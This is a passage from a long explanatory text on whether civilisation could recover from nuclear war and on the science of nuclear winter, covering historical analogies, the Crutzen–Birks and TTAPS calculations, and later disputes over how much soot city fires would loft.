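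Kahn liked to cite the Soviet recovery from the Second World War. By Wohlstetter's account, he pointed out that the Germans had occupied an area with 40 percent of the Soviet population and industry, and that the country had lost a third of its wealth and rebuilt in six years. This is a serious argument, since few countries have ever absorbed such losses. But the Soviet government never lost control of the Urals and Siberia. It had time in 1941 to move more than a thousand factories east, and the United States sent it food, trucks and machinery. A full nuclear exchange would have struck the whole country within hours, and the United States would have been its enemy instead of its supplier.

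West Germany and Japan recovered even more impressively. West German industry passed its pre-war output by about 1950, and Japan's economy did so a few years later, although bombing had burned out the centres of most of their large cities. Much of Germany's industrial plant could be repaired, and the great majority of skilled workers in both countries had survived. Germany had lost roughly a tenth of its people and Japan about 4 percent, far below OTA's range for a full exchange. Most importantly, both countries had outside help. The United States, whose factories and farms were intact, shipped them food, lent or gave them money and bought their exports, while occupying armies kept order. After a full exchange, the United States, the Soviet Union and most of Europe would all have needed help at once.

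The Black Death is a better test of recovery without a rescuer. Between 1347 and 1351 the plague killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people, a share comparable to the lower part of OTA's range. Governments, towns and the Church carried on, and in much of western Europe the surviving labourers eventually earned higher wages. This is strong evidence that mass death alone need not end a civilisation. But the plague left fields, tools, mills and houses intact, so each survivor had more to work with, whereas a nuclear war would destroy factories along with their workers. Most medieval Europeans were also farmers who grew most of their own food close to home and could manage without distant refineries or a national electricity grid. Even so, the population took well over a century to return to its earlier level.

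Pessimists could point to the fall of the western Roman Empire in the fifth century. As central government and long-distance trade broke down, cities shrank and many crafts declined. Rome's population fell from perhaps a million to a few tens of thousands. In Britain, people stopped making pottery on the wheel and building in mortared stone, and these skills took several generations to return. So a complex economy can collapse and not recover for centuries, even with a richer neighbour nearby. The eastern empire survived in Constantinople with its learning and administration, but its attempt to reconquer Italy did further damage. Yet Rome's decline was slow, and repeated wars and invasions gave the western provinces little chance to recover. Their people also had no printing press, so a technical work might exist in only a few copies, whereas twentieth-century survivors would have had millions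 of books.

No historical case combines the sudden death of a third or more of the population, the destruction of most industry and the ruin of nearly every country rich enough to help. The Black Death did not destroy industry, and Germany and Japan lost a smaller share of their people in the Second World War and had outside help to rebuild. The fall of Rome shows that a long dark age is possible, but it is little evidence of how likely one would be after a single catastrophe. Hirshleifer was right that history does not justify being certain that collapse would be permanent, but it cannot support the recovery times in Kahn's table either.

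### Does industry get only one chance?

The British astronomer Fred Hoyle (1964) argued in *Of Men and Galaxies* that an intelligent species gets "one chance, and one chance only" to develop advanced technology on its planet, which suggests that a collapse might be permanent. The first industrial societies started with coal, oil and rich ores that they could reach with simple equipment. They have used up the easiest deposits, and those that remain are often deeper, poorer or harder to process. Exploiting them takes powerful drills, pumps and refineries, which only an industrial society can make. If that society fails, its successors will lack both the machines to exploit these deposits and the resources to build those machines.

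Hoyle was answering the suggestion that some other species might take over if humans failed, and was not writing about nuclear war in particular. Another intelligent species might take millions of years to evolve, by which time most of our cities would have rusted and crumbled away, whereas human survivors of a nuclear war would be living among the ruins.

Metals are therefore the weaker part of his argument. Burning coal uses it up, but mined iron and copper remain in bridges, cars and electric cables, where they are often far purer than in any ore. Even badly rusted steel is a rich source of iron. OTA thought survivors could probably scavenge enough raw material from the ruins where their technology could no longer reach natural deposits. They would face fallout and rubble in some of the richest places, but radiation falls steeply with time, and they could begin with the scrap in undamaged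 towns.

Fuel is a harder problem, since nobody can salvage coal or oil that earlier generations have burned. But in the 1980s the United States, the Soviet Union, Australia and other countries still had vast coal deposits, including thick seams close enough to the surface to dig with modest equipment. Hoyle was therefore wrong to describe coal as gone, or soon to be gone. Survivors could also make iron with charcoal, as everyone did before the eighteenth century and as some Brazilian producers still do, and generate electricity from rivers. Charcoal requires a great deal of forest, however, so a society that depended on it would probably industrialise more slowly and on a smaller scale.

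Unlike the first industrialists, the survivors would also know that electric motors, vaccines and artificial fertiliser are possible, and they would have examples to take apart. In *The Knowledge* (2014), the astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell set out the basic science and techniques that a small community could use to begin again. He described a grace period in which survivors could live on what the old world had left behind while they relearned how to make things. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill thought that humanity would probably recover even from a very severe collapse, although he worried that continuing to burn the most accessible coal would make a later recovery harder.

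Books cannot fully replace the skills of experienced workers, and a modern factory depends on suppliers in hundreds of other trades. *The Effects of Nuclear War* nevertheless says that even a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy "under favorable circumstances". Those circumstances would have to include enough trade and security for people to specialise. If the survivors were scattered among isolated farms, they would spend nearly all their time growing food.

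The grace period would also end, because petrol goes stale within a year or two, machines seize up, and after 40 or 50 years most people who had run a power station or steelworks would be dead. The two pessimistic arguments are therefore stronger together. The breakdown that Sakharov described would not by itself keep people poor for centuries, and Hoyle's shortage of resources would not stop a society that began rebuilding within a generation. But if disorder lasted long enough for survivors to lose their skills and most of their machines, the remaining fuel and ore would be much harder to use.

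Sagan wrote in 1983 that the end of civilisation in at least the northern hemisphere was a widely accepted possibility, but a worldwide dark age would require industry to fail outside the countries under attack too. Brazil, Argentina, India and Australia had their own steelworks, universities and engineers, and most of their cities were unlikely targets. If those countries kept their economies going, they would preserve technical knowledge and could eventually sell machines to the north or send help. They would first have to cope with the loss of imported fuel, fertiliser and spare parts. They would also need harvests, but OTA's discussion of recovery assumed that the war would do no significant ecological damage.

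## How could smoke chill the Earth, and what did the first calculation find?

OTA's assumption about ecological damage began to look doubtful in 1982, when Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to make noon as dark as twilight over much of the northern hemisphere. The following year, the first nuclear winter calculation found that such smoke could keep the interiors of the northern continents below freezing for months.

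### From ozone to smoke

In 1981 the editor of *Ambio* asked Crutzen, a Dutch chemist at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Mainz, West Germany, to contribute to a special issue on the environmental consequences of nuclear war. According to his memoir, published in *Paul J. Crutzen* (Crutzen and Brauch, 2016), he planned to update the estimates of ozone loss, not to study smoke. Ozone was his field. He had shown in 1970 that nitrogen oxides limit the amount of ozone in the stratosphere, and this work later earned him a share of a Nobel Prize. Birks, of the University of Colorado, had worked on an earlier study of ozone loss after a nuclear war, and he joined Crutzen while on sabbatical in Mainz.

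Ozone loss turned out to be a smaller problem than smoke. Ambio's imaginary war used about 5,750 MT, mostly in warheads too small to do much damage to the ozone layer, and Crutzen and Birks's model showed no significant loss. But Crutzen had also studied burning vegetation. In 1978, on the way home to Boulder, Colorado, after measuring gases at cattle feedlots, he and his colleagues saw a large forest fire in the Rocky Mountains and collected air from its plume. He knew how much a big fire puts into the air, and he and Birks began to estimate how much a war would burn.

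In *The Atmosphere After a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon* (1982), Crutzen and Birks assumed that a million square kilometres of forest would burn, roughly the area of Denmark, Norway and Sweden combined. They estimated the smoke in two ways. The first used the weight of plant material in such a forest. If a quarter of it burned, and each ton burned gave off 75 kilograms of particles, the fires would produce about 400 million metric tons of smoke, or 400 teragrams (Tg). The second scaled up the smoke from ordinary forest fires in the United States and gave about 200 Tg.

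Only part of the smoke would be in the air at any moment. Crutzen and Birks assumed that the fires would burn for two months and that a typical particle would stay up for five to ten days, which leaves 17 to 67 Tg aloft. Spread over half of the northern hemisphere, that comes to 0.1 to 0.5 grams above each square metre of ground, no more than a pinch of salt. They calculated that this smoke would cut noon sunlight in summer by a factor of 2 to 150.

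In the 1982 paper they forecast darkness and expected important changes in land temperatures and winds, but they did not calculate those changes. They also predicted that once the air cleared, sunlight would act on the remaining gases to produce smog over much of the hemisphere, with enough ozone near the ground to damage crops. According to *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War*, scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory later found this unlikely because most of the ingredients would disappear before the sunlight returned.

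Crutzen and Birks suspected that burning cities might matter a great deal, but they had too little information to estimate how much smoke the fires would produce. Two years later, Crutzen, Galbally and Bruhl (1984) included urban and industrial fires in *Atmospheric Effects From Post-Nuclear Fires* and estimated that a war could produce more than 100 Tg of black smoke.

In September 1950, smoke from more than 100 forest fires in western Canada spread across the continent. In Washington, DC, it halved the sunlight on two cloudless days, and people could look directly at a lavender-coloured Sun. In *Nuclear Winter: A Matter of Degrees*, a review for Physics Today, the physicists Barbara Levi and Tony Rothman (1985) noted that the smoke had kept afternoon temperatures there an estimated several degrees Celsius below the forecast. They also found that two studies of nuclear weapons in the mid-1960s,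 one of them from RAND, had vaguely mentioned a possible effect of smoke on climate, but nobody had gone on to calculate it.

### Mars, volcanoes and the dinosaurs

The scientists who calculated how much smoke would cool the Earth had spent years studying dust. In 1971 the American spacecraft Mariner 9 reached Mars during a planet-wide dust storm. Its instruments showed that the dusty air was warmer than usual and the ground beneath it colder. Sagan, James Pollack and Brian Toon, the latter two of NASA's Ames Research Center, worked on the explanation and then applied the same physics to volcanoes on Earth. They calculated how much a major eruption should cool the planet, usually a fraction of a degree, and Sagan reported that the results agreed well with measurements.

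Richard Turco, of the research company R&D Associates, knew about nuclear weapons and had begun studying dust for a different reason. In 1980 a group led by the physicist Luis Alvarez and his son Walter, a geologist, proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by raising a cloud that blocked the Sun. According to *The Discovery of Global Warming*, a history of climate science, Turco and others built a computer model of a haze-filled atmosphere to investigate the idea. Turco's remaining collaborator was Thomas Ackerman, also at Ames.

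The five were already re-examining the Academy's 1975 conclusion about dust when they heard about Crutzen and Birks's work and added smoke to their calculations. They circulated a draft in the spring of 1983, and almost 100 scientists discussed it at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that April. The final version appeared in Science in December as Turco, Toon, Ackerman and colleagues (1983), *Nuclear Winter: Global Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Explosions*. It soon became known as TTAPS, from the authors' initials. Turco coined the phrase "nuclear winter", according to Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*.

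Their experience with volcanoes tested the method, but only against mild cooling. Tambora, an Indonesian volcano that erupted in 1815, cooled the world by about one degree. A model that is accurate for one degree of cooling may still be wrong for 30, when the winds, clouds and rain would also have changed.

### How smoke cools the ground

The flash of heat and the blast from a nuclear explosion start fires across a wide area. Smouldering fires give off a pale smoke that mostly scatters light. Flaming fires, especially those that burn oil, plastics and asphalt, give off soot, made of tiny black spheres of carbon that stick together in chains. Hot gases carry the soot upwards, and the hotter the fire, the higher it goes. A typical city fire would send its smoke between 1 and 7 kilometres up, and a firestorm might send some into the stratosphere.

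Normally, most sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground. The warm ground gives off infrared radiation, which is invisible heat. Water vapour, carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases absorb much of it and send part of it back down, which keeps the surface warmer. But soot several kilometres up absorbs sunlight before it reaches the ground, so the sunlight heats the smoky air instead.

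The ground, meanwhile, keeps losing heat as infrared radiation. Soot particles are usually less than a micrometre across, and many are far smaller. They block visible light, which has a wavelength of about half a micrometre, but have much less effect on infrared, whose wavelength is around 10 micrometres. Levi and Rothman put the difference at about a factor of ten. A cloud can therefore be nearly opaque to sunlight while letting most of the infrared escape.

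Levi and Rothman used a very simple model to show why the height of the smoke matters. An average of 340 watts of sunlight arrives above each square metre of the Earth. In the model, 30 percent of it reflects back to space and the ground absorbs the other 238 watts. The greenhouse gases absorb all the infrared from the ground and return half of it, so the ground receives another 238 watts. The ground settles at 30°C, the temperature at which it gives off the 476 watts it receives.

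Now suppose a layer of soot above the greenhouse gases absorbs all 340 watts. It radiates half up to space and half down, so only 170 watts travel towards the ground. The ground cools until it gives off just 170 watts. If the soot lies below the greenhouse gases instead, they still trap heat from the soot and the ground, and the ground cools much less.

| Arrangement | Temperature of the ground |
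|---|---|
| No smoke | 30°C |
| Smoke above the greenhouse gases | −39°C |
| Smoke below the greenhouse gases | 9°C |

The model is too simple for these temperatures to be forecasts. Even without smoke, its Earth is about 15 degrees too warm, because it leaves out the rising air that carries heat away from the ground. The soot is also idealised, since a real layer can't radiate infrared without absorbing some too.

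Penner and Haselman (1985), in *Smoke Inputs to Climate Models*, used a similar model to test that second simplification. When the smoke was high and let infrared through, the ground fell to −39°C again. When equally high smoke also blocked infrared, as a dense cloud might before it spread out, the ground stayed at 5°C. Dense smoke below the greenhouse gases had no effect on the surface temperature. Severe cooling therefore requires smoke that is high up, thick enough to block sunlight and thin enough to let infrared out, all of which TTAPS assumed from the start of its calculation.

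On an ordinary day, the ground heats the air next to it, and this air rises, forms clouds and often produces rain. A layer of warm smoke above cold ground would stop air from rising, much as the warm air of the stratosphere does. There would then probably be less rain to wash out the smoke, so it could stay in the air longer.

### How dark would 100 teragrams make it?

Scientists measure the dimming with a number called the optical depth. To find it, they multiply the mass of the smoke by its cross-section per gram and divide by the area that it covers:

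optical depth = mass × cross-section per gram ÷ area

The cross-section is the area of a light beam that one gram of particles blocks. Soot is so fine that one gram can block the light over several square metres. With the Sun directly overhead, the fraction of light that gets through is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of minus the optical depth, so each unit of optical depth reduces the beam to about 37 percent of its previous strength.

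If 100 Tg of smoke (100 trillion grams) were spread evenly over one hemisphere, which has an area of about 255 trillion square metres, each square metre would have 0.39 grams above it. With a cross-section of 5 square metres per gram, the optical depth would be 0.39 × 5, or just under 2, and 14 percent of the direct sunlight would reach the ground.

That figure applies when the Sun is directly overhead. When the Sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, its light travels twice as far through the smoke, which doubles the effective optical depth.

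| Smoke over one hemisphere | Optical depth | Direct light, Sun overhead | Direct light, Sun at 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Tg | 1.0 | 38 percent | 14 percent |
| 100 Tg | 2.0 | 14 percent | 2 percent |
| 200 Tg | 3.9 | 2 percent | 0.04 percent |

Doubling the smoke cuts the light by much more than half. With the Sun overhead, increasing the smoke from 100 to 200 Tg reduces the light sevenfold. This is why Crutzen and Birks estimated that the light would fall by a factor of anywhere from 2 to 150, even though their high estimate of the smoke overhead was only about five times their low one.

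The table exaggerates the darkness somewhat, because its cross-section of 5 square metres per gram includes light that the particles scatter as well as light they absorb, and much of the scattered light still reaches the ground. Levi and Rothman put absorption alone at 2 to 5 square metres per gram, and gave 2 as the TTAPS value. At 2 square metres per gram, 100 Tg of smoke has an optical depth of about 0.8 and absorbs a little over half of the light from an overhead Sun. The particles also stick together as they drift, and larger clumps block less light per gram. Penner and Haselman calculated that this clumping could reduce the cross-section by almost half before the smoke had mixed around the globe, and noted that earlier climate studies had ignored it.

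### The chain of calculations

TTAPS linked three models in sequence, so a mistake in the first would carry through to the last. The first described the war, including the number of explosions, their yields, heights and targets. The group used it to estimate how much smoke and dust would rise to each level of the atmosphere. The second tracked the particles as they stuck together, sank and washed out in rain. The third was a climate model of a single column of air. It used the sunlight and infrared passing up and down through the column, and the heat carried by rising air, to calculate how the ground temperature would change from day to day.

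In the baseline case, the two sides detonated 5,000 megatons in 10,400 explosions, with one fifth of the yield striking urban and industrial targets. Sagan published the main assumptions about urban fires in Foreign Affairs, so anyone can use them to check the amount of smoke.

| | Inner cities | Suburbs |
|---|---|---|
| Area burned | 12,000 square km | 230,000 square km |
| Fuel burned on each square centimetre | 10 grams | 1.5 grams |
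| Total fuel burned | 1,200 Tg | 3,450 Tg |
| Share that rises as smoke | 1.1 percent | 3.6 percent |
| Smoke | 13 Tg | 124 Tg |

The total is about 137 Tg. Levi and Rothman reconstructed the same fires and got 129 Tg, mainly because they used a slightly lower share of smoke for the suburbs. The group also assumed that half a million square kilometres of forest would burn, which added about 80 Tg, and that some fires would smoulder for a long time. Altogether the baseline war produced around 225 Tg of smoke.

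Nine tenths of the urban smoke in the calculation comes from the suburbs. The group expected firestorms in the inner cities, and assumed that these would produce less smoke per ton of fuel and that rain would immediately remove half of it. The result therefore depends heavily on how much of the suburbs would burn. Levi and Rothman pointed out that the area burned in the baseline case matched that of virtually every city of more than 100,000 people in the developed world, and considered it a very improbable upper limit. The next section covers the wider dispute over the amount of smoke.

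The explosions also raised 960 Tg of dust, but only a fraction was fine enough and high enough to stay up for long. Dust scatters more light than it absorbs, and much of the scattered light continues towards the ground, so a ton of dust has far less effect than a ton of soot.

### Five versions of the war

TTAPS covered several dozen wars, and Sagan chose five to show the range. The group used the values it considered most probable for the "nominal" cases and worse values it still thought plausible for the "severe" ones.

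| Case | Yield | Explosions | Yield of each warhead | Share of yield at ground level | Share of yield on cities and industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | 5,000 MT | 10,400 | 0.1–10 MT | 57 percent | 20 percent |
| 11. Nominal, nuclear forces only | 3,000 MT | 2,250 | 1–10 MT | 50 percent | None |
| 14. Nominal, cities only | 100 MT | 1,000 | 0.1 MT | None | 100 percent |
| 16. Severe, nuclear forces only | 5,000 MT | 700 | 5–10 MT | 100 percent | None |
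| 17. Severe, all targets | 10,000 MT | 16,160 | 0.1–10 MT | 63 percent | 15 percent |

Cases 11 and 16 contain dust but no smoke. Sagan called Case 11 highly conservative because it assumes that 3,000 MT of nuclear explosions would start no fires. Case 16 has six times as much fine dust per megaton as Case 11.

In the baseline case, average temperatures over land fell by roughly 35°C within a few weeks and stayed below freezing for more than a month. The group found that land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25°C for many wars of several thousand megatons. By comparison, Sagan noted that the Earth typically cools by about 10 degrees in an ice age, though that cooling happens far more slowly and lasts for thousands of years.

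Average daylight across the hemisphere fell to a few percent of normal, about as dark as under heavy cloud. At that level many plants can barely make as much food as they use. For more than a week, people in the northern mid-latitudes might not be able to see even at midday. In Case 17 the average fell to about 0.1 percent, low enough to stop photosynthesis. In both cases, full daylight took a year or more to return.

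The group separated the effects of dust and smoke by leaving out one at a time. Without smoke, a war cooled the land by at most about 7°C, but the land was still several degrees colder than normal after 300 days. Without dust, the cold was severe but ended sooner. This was because smoke mostly stayed in the troposphere, where the model's rain could remove it, while the fireballs carried much of the fine dust into the stratosphere. The dust results also roughly match the cooling after Tambora. Levi and Rothman noted that the dust-only war cooled the land by an average of about 3°C over the first year on the model's planet, which had no oceans. That is consistent with about 1°C for the real northern hemisphere.

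The group had also re-examined fallout. They estimated that in a 5,000-megaton war, people in the northern mid-latitudes, far from any target, might receive up to 50 rads of external radiation over days to weeks, and at least as much again from contaminated food, water and air. A dose of about 450 rads over a short time kills half of healthy adults who have good medical care. In 1990, Turco, Toon and colleagues wrote in *Climate and Smoke* that this estimate was about ten times higher than earlier ones and that scientists now generally accepted it.

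### A hundred megatons on cities

Case 14 attracted the most attention. It used only 2 percent of the baseline yield but produced cooling about as sharp. The optical depth stayed above 2 for weeks, and land temperatures remained below freezing for months. If this was right, a very small share of the arsenals could cause a climatic disaster. Sagan later proposed a rough threshold for the number of warheads, which became central to his political argument.

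The amount of smoke depends on what burns. All 1,000 warheads in Case 14 exploded above city centres, which hold more fuel per square metre than anywhere else, and none hit missile silos in open country. But the group also raised the share of burned material in inner cities that it assumed would become smoke and stay in the air, from 1.1 percent in the baseline case to 3.3 percent in Case 14.

The published accounts differ about the fuel. Sagan's notes give 10 grams burned per square centimetre, as in the baseline case, but Levi and Rothman wrote that the group had doubled the amount. Their version fits the results better. The case is supposed to produce 60 percent as much smoke as the baseline, or about 135 Tg. Levi and Rothman estimated that the fires covered about a tenth of the urban area in the baseline case, or some 24,000 square kilometres. If 3.3 percent of the fuel becomes smoke,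 that area gives about 158 Tg at 20 grams per square centimetre, but only 79 Tg at 10 grams. They calculated that the new assumptions gave almost ten times as much smoke from city centres as the baseline assumptions would have.

They also objected to calling this war small. Sagan wrote of 100 burning city centres, but Levi and Rothman calculated that so much smoke would require fires in the centres of about 1,000 cities, home to more than 500 million people. Case 14 is good evidence that the number of megatons is a poor guide to the effect on climate. It is much weaker evidence that a limited war would cause a nuclear winter, because it combines an attack on practically every large city in the developed world with less favourable assumptions about smoke.

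### What a single column of air leaves out

The climate model was one-dimensional. It represented the whole hemisphere as one average column of air, with height but no latitude or longitude. In the model, smoke covered the hemisphere evenly from the start, there was no wind, and sunlight stayed constant at its annual average, day and night.

The model's lack of oceans mattered most. Water stores a lot of heat, so the sea would cool by only a few degrees and winds from it would warm the land. The group ran the model once with a land surface and once with a water surface. They used the difference to estimate that cooling would be about 30 percent smaller in the middle of continents and 70 percent smaller near coasts. A drop of 35°C would then become about 25°C in Kansas or Kazakhstan and about 10°C in coastal Portugal.

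Sagan made a similar allowance in Foreign Affairs, where he wrote that atmospheric circulation might reduce the cooling by some 30 percent, so that a drop of 40°C would become one of 30°C. He left this correction out of the rest of the article, however, "to provide a small margin of safety". Such a margin is sensible in engineering, but in a forecast it meant that the published temperatures were colder than Sagan thought likely.

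The model left out two effects, either of which could have kept the smoke up longer than the group calculated. It assumed that rain removed particles from the whole troposphere, although the upper part may be very dry, and it did not include the suppression of vertical mixing by warm smoke. Sagan thought the worst of the cold and dark might conceivably last for more than a year.

The model also had no seasons. It started from a yearly average of about 13°C, so a drop of 35 degrees took the land to −22°C. A continental interior in July might start at 28°C. The full drop would still bring it well below freezing, but a drop of 25 degrees would leave it at 3°C, which would harm a wheat crop but is not a hard frost. In January, there would be less sunlight to lose and much of the land would already be frozen.

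Smoke blocks the most sunlight when it is spread evenly. If smoke with an optical depth of 2 covers the entire hemisphere, 14 percent of the direct light from an overhead Sun gets through. If the same smoke gathers over half of the area, the optical depth there is 4 and only 2 percent gets through, but the other half receives all of its direct light, so the average is 51 percent. Real smoke would begin as thousands of separate plumes. In TTAPS, the plumes encircle the Earth within one to two weeks, so the gaps between them would matter most at the start.

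Turco and colleagues knew about these limits and later described the 1983 results as first-order estimates, meaning they hoped to have found the right general size of the effect. In that later account, the average land surface cooled by 10 to 25°C and continental interiors by as much as 30 to 35°C.

Several groups with more realistic models soon reported broadly similar cooling, and Sagan cited half a dozen confirmations. The Livermore scientists warned that this agreement was "somewhat deceptive", because nearly everyone had started with the same assumptions about the amount of smoke and where it would go. The new models confirmed that a thick, high layer of smoke would chill the land, but could not confirm that a war would create one. Three-dimensional models later changed the estimates of how large the cooling would be and how long it would last.

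### Why weapons tests had caused no winter

By 1963, when a treaty ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, the two countries had exploded hundreds of megatons in the open air. Nobody had detected any cooling, so sceptics could reasonably ask why a war would be different. Sagan answered that the tests took place one at a time over many years, so the atmosphere could clear between them, and that they took place over scrub desert, coral atolls, tundra and wasteland, where there was almost nothing to burn.

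The figures in the TTAPS cases support his point about dust. At Case 11's rate of 25,000 tons of fine dust per megaton, 400 MT of tests would have raised 10 Tg over nearly two decades. The war in Case 11, one of the mildest of the five cases, raised 75 Tg almost at once.

The nuclear tests provide no evidence either way about the effect of smoke. Only the explosions at Hiroshima and Nagasaki had set fire to cities. The Hiroshima fire burned about 11 square kilometres and, under the baseline assumptions for an inner city, would have put about 12,000 tons of smoke into the air, less than a ten-thousandth of the urban smoke in the baseline war.

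## How much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere?

The cold in the 1983 calculation came from smoke that stayed several kilometres up for weeks, and much of the scientific argument since then has been about how much of it a war would put there. Nobody has measured the smoke from a modern city burning after a nuclear attack, so scientists estimate it by multiplying six numbers:

soot in the upper atmosphere = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per ton burned × share that escapes the rain × share that rises high enough

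An error in any of these factors changes the estimate in proportion. If each were uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, the highest possible estimate would be about 4,000 times the lowest. The errors would probably partly cancel out, so the real uncertainty is smaller but still very large.

### The Research Council's baseline

The National Research Council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985) assumed that in a 6,500-megaton war, 1,000 megatons would set fire to cities and another 1,000 to forests.

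| | Cities | Forests |
|---|---|---|
| Area set alight per megaton | 250 square km | 250 square km |
| Fuel per square metre | 40 kg | 20 kg |
| Share of the fuel that burns | 75 percent | 20 percent |
| Smoke per ton burned | 20 kg | 30 kg |
| Total smoke | 150 Tg | 30 Tg |

The figure for cities already allows for rain over the fires, which the committee expected to wash out half the smoke. About a fifth of the remaining 180 Tg would be soot. The committee thought anything from about 20 to 650 Tg was plausible, so the war might produce too little smoke to matter much or several times more than TTAPS had assumed.

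The area burned was one of the Research Council's more cautious assumptions. For each unit of yield, the fire at Hiroshima covered about four times as much ground as the Council assumed. Even at Nagasaki, where hills shielded much of the city from the flash, the fire covered about 40 percent more. A blast wave can blow out flames lit by the flash, but it also breaks gas pipes, scatters burning debris and blocks the streets that firefighters need. Field tests of whether blast puts out fires had given contradictory results, and the committee judged that on balance blast would help a mass fire to develop.

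### How much is there to burn?

The Research Council estimated the fuel by multiplying the area of the fires by a typical amount per square metre. Another method is to add up everything flammable that a country contains. Bing, a scientist at Livermore, did this in 1985 for the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. He estimated that the two alliances had about 6,400 Tg of wood, paper and cloth, 580 Tg of stored oil, 340 Tg of plastics and 340 Tg of asphalt roofing. Turco and colleagues reproduced these estimates in their 1990 review.

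Bing's estimate of the flammable material in both alliances comes to about 7,700 Tg, only slightly more than the 7,500 Tg that burned in cities in the Research Council's scenario. If Bing was right, almost everything flammable in both alliances would have had to burn in that scenario, including the contents of towns that no warhead hit. Other inventories were higher, and Turco and colleagues took about 10,100 Tg as a middle value. They expected a war with many military and industrial targets to burn between a quarter and three quarters of the fuel in the warring countries' cities.

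The estimates for forests fell much further. Small and Bush (1985), writing in Science, listed military targets in the countryside and worked out what grew around each one and how often it would be dry enough to burn. Many missile silos stand among fields and grassland, where there is little to burn, so Small and Bush estimated much less smoke than earlier studies had. Turco and colleagues adopted Small and Bush's estimate of 150 Tg of burning vegetation, compared with 1,000 Tg in the Research Council's baseline, and calculated that it would yield less than half a teragram of soot. Forest fires had led Crutzen and Birks to the problem in 1982, but by 1990 they made up very little of the estimated smoke.

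Small and his colleagues later applied the same target-by-target method to cities. They examined 4,300 target areas in the United States and estimated that fires there would produce 37 Tg of smoke, according to the National Academies report of 2025. The estimate covers only one of the countries at war, but it has a firmer basis than estimates that assume how much city area would burn, because it starts from actual places.

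The concentration of the fuel matters as well as the total. A firestorm is thought to need at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, with half the buildings alight at once, light winds and a burning area of more than 1.3 square kilometres. Hamburg had about 156 kilograms per square metre when it burned in 1943. Hiroshima had an estimated 39, and the 40-kilogram minimum is based on that estimate, so it is only a rough guide.

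Bush and colleagues found in 1991 that American cities averaged only 14 to 21 kilograms of combustible material per square metre. City centres can hold far more, but residential districts in the southern United States had less than 8 kilograms. A warhead over a business district might therefore cause a firestorm, while one over a suburb might cause a slower, wind-driven fire. This weakens the original TTAPS baseline, which relied on smoke from the suburbs and assumed they held 30 kilograms per square metre.

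### Revisions that cancelled out

By the end of the 1980s, Turco and his co-authors had changed nearly all of their original inputs, but they found that the changes had a surprisingly small net effect.

| | TTAPS, 1983 | Review, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction lumber and some other fuels | Early, high estimates | A half to a third as much |
| Soot per ton of fuel | About 5 kg | About 21 kg |
| Share of smoke from city fires that rain removes at once | 25 to 50 percent | 10 to 25 percent |
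| Optical depth, counting absorption only | About 1.4 | About 2.3 |

Turco and colleagues wrote that soot increased five- to sixfold, although the totals in their review imply an increase of about fourfold. Small stacks of wood burned in the open had given off up to 0.4 percent of their weight as soot. Larger stacks with a restricted air supply had given off as much as 3 percent, and the group thought these were more like fires inside concrete and steel buildings. The group settled on 1 percent for wood, 6 percent for oil, 8 percent for plastics and 10 percent for asphalt.

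Their new central estimate was 105 Tg of soot from 5,075 Tg of fuel, with a range of 20 to 290 Tg. This is not directly comparable with the 225 Tg of smoke in the 1983 baseline, because most of that smoke was pale, oily material that absorbs little light. A gram of soot absorbs three or four times as much light as a gram of the 1983 smoke. Oil, plastics and asphalt made up less than a fifth of the fuel in the new estimate but produced about three fifths of the soot, so an attack on refineries and fuel depots could have a disproportionately large effect.

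The revisions to the disputed theory's figures came from separate measurements, many of them by other groups, although a reader might be suspicious that they led back to nearly the original answer. Later measurements of soot point to a lower total. The National Academies committee cites 7.7 grams of soot per kilogram for burning buildings, and 39 to 53 grams for oil that burned on the sea after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. Applying the first figure to the wood, plastics and asphalt in the 1990 estimate, and the second to the oil, reduces the total from 105 to about 60 Tg, which is still a very large amount of soot.

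### Will it rain out?

A big fire makes its own cloud. Hot air carries water vapour upwards, where it condenses on particles, and rain may wash some of the smoke back down. "Black rain" fell on Hiroshima after the bombing.

Turco and colleagues gave two reasons to expect that rain would not remove most of the soot. First, fresh soot repels water. In laboratory tests, only about 1 percent of soot particles from kerosene formed cloud droplets, compared with 25 to 75 percent of particles from wood smoke. Second, a large fire fills its cloud with so many particles that the water spreads among droplets too small to fall.

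The US Air Force's geophysics laboratory simulated the cloud over a burning city with a three-dimensional model. In most of the five runs, rain removed less than 5 percent of the smoke (Muench, Banta and colleagues, 1988, *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict*). At Livermore, Joyce Penner and a colleague calculated that clouds might capture up to 60 percent. Turco's group objected that the Livermore calculation treated soot as if it attracted water, and put the loss in the same simulation at about 10 percent.

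The objection was reasonable for kerosene soot but weaker for other kinds. In one experiment with crude oil, droplets in a fog chamber captured from 10 to 95 percent of the soot. Particles also take up water more readily as they age and collect other material. In 2025, the National Academies committee still listed the removal of smoke by rain as a major unknown.

### How high would it go?

Smoke rises in two stages. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* (Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, 1986) covers the plume's climb and early spread separately from the slower processes that follow. In the first stage, the heat of the fire lifts the smoke within minutes or hours. Climate modellers in the 1980s placed the smoke's midpoint, with half above and half below, at heights ranging from 2.8 to 6.5 kilometres. Simulations of city-sized fires put perhaps 10 percent of the smoke directly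 into the lower stratosphere.

In the second stage, called self-lofting, the Sun warms the smoky air, which rises further. Turco and colleagues cited simulations of a July war in which 25 to 40 percent of the smoke escaped removal by rain if it started low, and up to 60 percent if it started higher. The amount that stays up for a year or more could therefore be several times what the fires put directly into the stratosphere. But in the first few days, weather fronts might wash out as much as a third of the smoke before sunlight can lift it, if its particles take up water easily.

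In newer models, the height to which a fire first lifts its smoke depends on water vapour, fuel, wind and the fire's shape. Water vapour releases heat when it condenses in the plume, and the National Academies committee found that this can raise the plume's top by several kilometres. More fuel makes the plume taller, while wind makes it shorter by mixing cool air into it. A wide, compact fire sends smoke higher than a long, thin fire of the same area.

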